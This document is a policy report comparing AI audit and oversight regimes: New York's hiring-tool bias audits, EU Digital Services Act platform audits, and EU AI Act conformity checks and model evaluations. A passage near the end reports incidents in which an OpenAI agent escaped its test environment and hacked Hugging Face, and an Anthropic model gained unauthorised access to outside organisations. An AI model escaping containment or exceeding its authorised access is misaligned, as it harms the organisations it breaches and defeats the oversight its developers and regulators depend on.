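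In the worked example, suppose 50 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 21/150, or 14%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 71/150, or 47%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.58. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the 70% figure is a worst case, because the method assigns every unknown person to one group. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

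### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller found that it received very few. In September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, a spokesperson said there had been no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, writing for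 DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that callers often ended up at other agencies and that one was told to take the complaint to the employer. They also say the system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

Misrouted calls explain only part of the low number of complaints. The city's guide asks complainants for the tool's name, its type and any notice they received. Someone whose employer ignored the law would have received no notice and usually would not know the tool's name.

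The Comptroller also checked the department's own review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Nobody has fully investigated them, so the true number could be lower. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or the city's technology office to make its determinations.

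The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which list employers that had posted audits. It was therefore checking the employers that had done the most to comply, and its review could not find an employer that used a tool without posting an audit.

### The city's reply, and 2026

In June 2025, before the Comptroller reported, the department's commissioner told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources when the law passed. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also describes an "education-first approach" to employers.

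In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints better, monitor the yearly deadline and use the technology office more. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

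Those refusals weaken the rest of the department's reply. With so few complaints and no search for silent employers, it would have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if non-compliance was widespread. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement permissible but rare. In either case, the department needs no special power to read employers' public websites.

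Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. That makes action under Local Law 144 more likely. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, though, and Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, a legal review from August 2026, reports no fine against any employer.

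That review describes the same duties to audit, publish and notify as the city's 2023 guide. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out its central feature, the bias audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Cunningham and Witt note that courts and the state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account in discrimination cases. Employers will therefore have a reason to test their tools, but they won't have to show applicants the results.

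## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), an auditor has to judge whether a large online service complied with dozens of legal duties, whereas New York's hiring law prescribes a single calculation. One of the DSA duties requires the service to assess its own effects on fundamental rights, civic debate and public health. Those effects depend heavily on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees.

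The Act's strictest rules cover "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them. There were 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

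### The yearly cycle

The cycle starts with a self-assessment. Article 34, as reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, including its algorithms. The company must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, it must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

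Article 37 also requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor may not sell it other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit it for more than 10 years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result.

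If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out its response. The auditor cannot compel the company to act, and the company may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative steps it has taken.

Under Article 42, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and its response to the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full versions.

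### How the auditor must work

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the method, much of it borrowed from financial auditing. The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. Before starting, the auditor estimates the audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, for each duty. It has three components:

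- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes with the service or the duty. A video site popular with children has a higher inherent risk on child safety than a hotel booking site.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's internal checks fail to prevent or correct an error or omission in what it tells the auditor.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses it too.

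Financial auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to calculate audit risk, though the regulation prescribes no formula or target. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 60% and control risk at 50%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5), or about 17%. If better internal checks reduce control risk to 20%, the limit rises to about 42%, and the auditor can do much less testing.

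For every duty, auditors must test the company's internal controls and analyse the evidence of compliance, including evidence about algorithms. They must test the algorithm itself only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. The regulation's preamble suggests simulated environments, automated data collection from the live service and adversarial testing.

The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A service that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40, so the conclusions on individual duties are much more informative.

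### Results of the published rounds

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, carried out 17 of them, according to an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat and Google Search. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting.

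Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 services. KPMG's later *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 16 (84%), perhaps because it treats reports without an overall opinion separately. In the second round, in late 2025, 23 services published audits. Nineteen received a negative opinion, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

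The share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds of audits, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These figures come from a firm that performs such audits. They probably overstate the improvement, because they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, four services were new in the second round, and X had replaced its most critical auditor.

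The second-round results for five duties differ widely:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
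| Give researchers public data (Article 40(12)) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Services most often failed the notification duty, which is among the easiest to check because auditors can see whether a notification arrived on time with the required information. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43% in a year. Auditors seldom failed a service on the broad duties to assess and reduce risks, but they usually attached comments. KPMG attributes the number of comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35.

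Companies changed some practices between the rounds. KPMG describes new contact points, support for more languages and clearer explanations of what drives recommendations, although the explanations for many services still gave little detail about how each factor is weighted. Several services stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether. Companies made many of the improvements midway through the audited year, and KPMG found little evidence so far that the fixes to content moderation last.

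Civil society groups saw less progress in the risk assessments themselves. EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, written with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, found "no meaningful evolution" between the first two sets of reports in how services address threats to elections and civic debate. ECNL analysed three rounds of assessments for EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) and considers them unlikely to provide meaningful accountability. These judgments are compatible with KPMG's figures. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure, and a company can do both without identifying the right risks.

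*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first documents from the third round on 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

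### What happened to one finding

X's first audit, by FTI, found basic gaps in the company's risk assessment. FTI compared the assessment with Article 34(2), which requires a company to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each systemic risk. X said it had assessed data-related risks in a separate document but did not provide it.

FTI also examined a policy that X calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X's assessment treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to consider also that leaving such posts online may increase the risk. FTI gave negative conclusions on Article 34(2) and on the mitigation duty in Article 35(1), the only negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round. These findings were about documents, so FTI did not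 need to measure what X's recommender system showed to users.

X declined to carry out the recommendations of FTI, its first-round auditor. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on any of X's duties in that round, but BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. This seems to conflict with the regulation's rule that a negative opinion follows from a negative conclusion.

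The published reports therefore record no remedy for the finding. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU audit rules require it periodically to protect independence. FTI may also have read the law too strictly. But X's reasons for waiting would apply to almost any finding made during an investigation, and DSA investigations can last for years.

BDO was following a common practice. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises its members in many cases to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating because, it says, the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook in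 the first round.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for withholding an opinion because of an investigation. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach an opinion, but it does not mention investigations, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. I find the auditors' argument weak because an auditor's job is to report what the available evidence supports. FTI did so while the Commission was investigating X. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

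### Who sets the benchmark

The DSA uses words such as "timely", "frequently" and "effective" without attaching numbers to them, so someone has to decide what they require before compliance can be audited. Holznagel found that EY's report on Facebook generally copied the legal text as the audit criterion and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation.

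The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation in a timely manner, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. An auditor who adopts that definition can check whether Facebook met the 72-hour limit, but does not assess whether that is soon enough. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook first blocks users, for 24 hours, after seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient. This threshold is publicly known only because the audit report published it, which is one benefit of the audits.

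Without an agreed interpretation of a duty, auditors can also pass platforms under different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how audits of eight platforms treated the duty to let users label paid promotions. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and checked compliance with varying rigour.

This approach works least well for recommender systems. The DSA entitles users to at least one version of a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save users' choice of this version. EY did not raise the problem in its audits, and Holznagel suggests that EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require. For YouTube, EY inspected documentation and code and confirmed that the main factors in the recommender system matched YouTube's public description. This is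 a useful check on YouTube's honesty, but it does not show what the system recommends to a 13-year-old. EY expressly gave no opinion in its report on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms.

In the auditors' defence, the preamble to the Commission's regulation states that audit criteria "should be based on" the benchmarks that the company submits. If a company meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts that benchmark, the preamble prescribes a "positive with comments" opinion rather than a "negative" one. KPMG sees a need for further guidance on Articles 34 and 35.

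Holznagel replies that a regulation on audit methods cannot override Article 37, which requires an assessment of compliance with the DSA itself. He reads "benchmarks" as shared units of measurement. The regulation partly supports him, since it also requires auditors to examine whether a company identified its risks "appropriately" and whether its measures are effective. It therefore lets auditors judge the substance but also gives them an official excuse not to, which most have a commercial reason to accept.

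Outside benchmarks can spare auditors from having to invent a standard. Under the July 2025 guidelines, for example, a website such as Pornhub cannot rely on visitors to state their own age, and high-risk content requires age verification. The guidelines cannot fully explain FTI's finding, though, because FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, before the guidelines became a usual benchmark. Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on the whole DSA on 4 December 2026. The Commission must complete the review by November 2027.

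### Researchers as a second check

Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to obtain data. One, under Article 40(12), is to ask a service directly for data already public on its site, including real-time data where technically possible. Both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations qualify, as long as they study systemic risks in the EU.

To get non-public data, a researcher at a recognised research organisation must apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. The researcher can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator where the company is established (Ireland's, for Facebook and YouTube) makes the final decision. If that coordinator approves the application, it grants the researcher "vetted researcher" status and sends the company a reasoned request for the data. It can end the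 access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules that the Commission had adopted in July took effect. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes a new online portal where researchers, companies and coordinators can handle applications. KPMG reports that no company received a request for non-public data in the period covered by the 2025 audits, and about half the services had the relevant provisions marked "not applicable". The favourable audit results on vetted access therefore concern procedures that nobody had yet used. It is unclear how many applications coordinators have approved since then.

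Researchers could fill some of the gaps that auditors leave. They choose their own questions, the company doesn't pay them, and they can publish results that an auditor would have no reason to look for. But they have no duty to cover every service each year, and the regulator must agree that they need the data before they can get it.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The decision also concerned a misleading verification badge and an inadequate public archive of advertisements. It did not settle the separate investigation into X's handling of systemic risks, on which FTI had reported.

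The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Scott puts all DSA fines so far at €870 million, including €550 million for the Chinese marketplace AliExpress and about €200 million for its rival Temu. The European Commission had earlier accused Temu, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, of failing to reduce the risk of illegal products. None of the fines appears to punish a defective audit or a refusal to follow an auditor's recommendations.

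### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission had made no further designations by mid-October, when Peers (2026) updated the legal summary *Digital Services Act*.

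The public may not see the first audit report on ChatGPT until about March 2028. Under the Commission's regulation, the audited period begins four months after a service is notified of its designation, which for ChatGPT means around the end of 2026. The auditor must finish the report within a year of the start of that period, and OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it. The report will cover less than a full year, because the auditor needs part of the 12 months to do the work.

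The audit must cover every DSA duty that applies to search engines, including risk assessment, mitigation and data access for researchers, as well as any codes of conduct that OpenAI has signed. Some duties, such as the article on protecting minors, apply to "online platforms", a separate category. The auditor would probably examine ChatGPT's effects on children through the risk assessment instead, since Article 34 requires that assessment to cover the rights of the child.

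The regulation's preamble discusses chat functions based on large language models, and advises auditors to assess the company's internal controls first, then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. Samples must also reflect significant changes to the service during the audited period, which matters for a chatbot whose underlying model may change several times a year.

Benchmarks will probably be a bigger problem for AI chatbots than for social media. According to Scott and Jahangir, Google's 2026 risk assessment added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The DSA does not define an acceptable level of either risk. Unless the Commission issues guidance before the audit begins, OpenAI will propose the first benchmarks.

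## Product checks before sale under the EU AI Act

ChatGPT's first audit under the DSA will cover months when the public was already using it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats some AI systems as products and requires a check before anyone sells them or puts them into service. Most "high-risk" systems do not need an outside audit, although it is commonly believed that they all do. For example, the maker of software that screens job applicants may do the check itself.

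### How EU product law works

EU toy law sets a general requirement that toys for small children have no parts a child could choke on. A technical standard makes this testable by specifying a small cylinder that no loose part may fit entirely inside. European standards organisations write such standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the toy meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers may depart from the standard but must then prove compliance another way.

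The manufacturer has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, it does this alone or with a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised for the work. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, and many products carry it without any outside check. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can test products and order companies to repair, withdraw or recall them.

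The AI Act puts similar duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, the company that markets the system under its own name and usually also developed it. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Many are open-ended. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and there is no test for that as simple as the cylinder.

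### Which systems need a notified body

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or helps to keep safe, a product that already needs a third-party check under other EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the rules for each group, although the July 2026 amendments have since changed those for products:

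| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Any Annex III use except biometrics | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever must check the product under its own law |

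When a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check, a public market surveillance authority carries it out instead of a notified body.

According to the Act's preamble, the limit on outside checks is appropriate for at least an initial phase because certifiers' experience is in product safety, where the risks are different. The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas through secondary legislation, but it must first consider how well self-checks prevent harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

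Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products instead of using a notified body, if they have followed harmonised standards on every relevant point. The EU's amending regulation confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component, as long as they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. It also excludes software used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements that apply by August 2028.

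The regulator commissions the check for a small group of biometric systems. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for assessing a biometric system if it is part of a very large online platform or, in most cases, if it runs on its provider's own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, and the provider pays the fee.

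### The two procedures compared

Annex VI of the original Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets out the self-check. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents) meets the Act's requirements. It checks its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. Finally, it confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

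A notified body covers much of the same ground but can demand evidence and refuse approval. The steps in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, an online copy of the procedure, compare with the self-check like this:

| Step | Provider's own check | Check by a notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider verifies its own procedures | The body assesses them and gives a reasoned decision |
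| Documentation | The provider examines its own file | The body examines the file and may demand more evidence |
| Testing | The provider's tests are enough | The body must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it |
| Training and test data | The provider already holds them | The body gets full access where relevant and necessary |
| Trained model | The provider already holds it | The body gets access only if other reasonable means have failed |
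| Result | The provider signs a declaration | The body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons, and the provider signs only after approval |
| Afterwards | The provider monitors the system | The provider also reports planned changes, and the body makes periodic audits |

Even a notified body, the official certifier, can get white-box access to a system only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and respect trade secret law. A provider cannot submit the same application to several notified bodies at once. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

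### A CV-screening tool

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples is in the EU and buys a new version of its screening tool in early 2028. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants does not qualify.

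The developer prepares the documentation, completes its own check and signs the declaration. It adds a CE marking, which can be digital, and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for 10 years in case an authority asks for it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the hospital starts using the tool to screen applicants. The Act requires the developer to examine its data for possible bias, but does not prescribe a statistic such as New York's impact ratio or require the developer to publish one. If the hospital is public, it must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

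Developers may not have to do even the self-check for an older version. The rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027, and systems already in use before then are exempt. According to the amending regulation's preamble, this exemption covers a whole "type and model". If one customer lawfully bought the tool in November 2027, the developer could keep selling the same design to new customers without any conformity assessment.

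### An AI medical device

Suppose another company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible tumours. EU medical device law sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, and it moves to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. Every class from IIa upwards needs a notified body, so the X-ray software needs one regardless of the AI Act. That requirement also makes the software high-risk under the Act.

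In one combined assessment, the notified body examines the clinical evidence that device law requires, compliance with the AI requirements, and the company's quality management. If nearly all the training images came from one manufacturer's scanners, the body could demand tests on images from other scanners, run those tests itself, or refuse the certificate. The developer of the hiring tool could decide alone that a similar gap in its data did not matter.

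An outside check does not guarantee that a product is safe, since notified bodies have certified dangerous medical devices. The AI part of the check may also shrink, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equivalent protection and which AI Act requirements can be limited as a result. Until it does, device makers cannot be sure which AI Act requirements they will have to meet.

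### Dates, standards and notified bodies

After the 2026 amendments, these are the main dates for product checks and general-purpose models:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models and rules for designating notified bodies began to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
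| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The standards are more than a year late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

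If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, the provider of a biometric system will have to use a notified body. The developer of a hiring tool will still check its own product, but will not have a presumption of conformity.

National governments have also been slow to set up the system for designating notified bodies. As a stopgap, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI requirements if an authority has checked their independence and competence. According to the regulation's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for medical devices begin. The binding text only requires the bodies to apply for designation by the January 2028 deadline. Unless authorities interpret the text generously, device makers will depend on how quickly governments process those applications.

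Certification bodies will be designated for specific types of AI technology. The amendments list separate codes for systems that process images, text or structured data, for generative AI, and for newer types such as AI agents. This is meant to stop a body that understands X-ray software from certifying an AI agent it isn't competent to assess.

### Systems that change after the check

Unlike a toy, a hiring tool may be updated every month after it is sold, so customers may soon be using a different version from the one that was checked. The Act's main answer is to require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

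This rule might not have caught the fault in the hiring tool's March update, which made the tool misread career breaks as missing experience. A developer that did not notice the fault would probably have treated the update as routine. Even if it had recognised the update as a substantial modification, it would have repeated its own check and might have missed the fault again.

A system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new assessment for changes its provider planned in advance. A developer might document that its tool will retrain each month on recruiters' decisions while keeping accuracy within stated limits. This exemption is sensible because monthly reassessment would be impractical, but the limits protect applicants only if they cover the right things. A limit on overall accuracy could miss a fault that affects 8% of applicants.

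A hospital that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider and takes over the duty to assess it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then give the hospital technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The developer is exempt if it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

The Act also requires post-market monitoring. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers must watch for problems and report them to the provider. The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan and instead require it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin. A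 plan that included comparing rejection rates before and after the update could have caught the March fault.

The objection to checking before sale seems right to me about a system's outputs, because results from one version may be a poor guide to the next. It is weaker against a check of the provider's procedures, since a company with a sound routine for testing updates will apply it to every version. An outsider examines those procedures for the X-ray software and returns periodically, but nobody outside the company has to examine them for the hiring tool unless an authority decides to investigate.

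### What authorities may inspect

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. An authority can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request. It must need the code to assess compliance, and tests based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

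The bookkeeper's case depends on the hospital's own hiring records, which are not part of the developer's training data. Article 74 also extends the general powers of EU market surveillance law to deployers, so an authority could seek records from the hospital as well as files from the developer. Because the authority must keep confidential information secret, applicants might not receive any documents from its investigation.

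Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also see the documents when their work requires it. Since the amendments, requests under the Act go to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. These bodies keep any separate powers to ask a company directly.

The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on one of its models, the AI Office could enter OpenAI's premises in the EU, copy records and order the company to explain the system. It could also appoint independent auditors to help. The office can choose whether to use these powers, whereas a notified body's examination, where required, always takes place before a system is first sold.

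### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no conformity assessment and carry no CE marking. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Providers that follow the Code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models.

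Signatories with systemic-risk models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to their own testing. The Code allows two exceptions:

- **Similar safety.** The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier reference model that the signatory knows well enough to compare.
- **No evaluator.** The signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

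Both exceptions have practical reasons. Repeating every outside test for a minor release would waste scarce expertise, and a company cannot hire evaluators if none are available. But the signatory makes the comparison and runs the search itself, so how strict the exceptions are depends on how strictly the AI Office reviews their use. The evaluations are also not audits, because the evaluators give no opinion on whether the company complies with the Act.

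According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested is not enough to check compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents national governments. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code.

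The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, could make this access much deeper than a notified body normally gets. It can include the model's weights (its learned parameters) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, which helps keep the company from learning the tests. The Commission also chooses the experts, after considering any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert.

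No Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public by early December 2026, but one could be under way, since Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce it. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

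Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reports that the EU AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

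*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who had already warned in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Under the July regulation, the Commission can also temporarily block a model before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach. If the companies' answers leave their compliance in doubt, the AI Office will have grounds for an Article 92 evaluation.

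## Audits of frontier developers against their own safety commitments

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly opinion from an outside auditor on whether a developer complies with the law. The developer first publishes a safety framework, which describes how it will recognise and reduce the worst risks from its models. The auditor then checks whether the developer did what the framework says. Outside evaluators who test general-purpose models under the EU's Code of Practice give no opinion on legal compliance.

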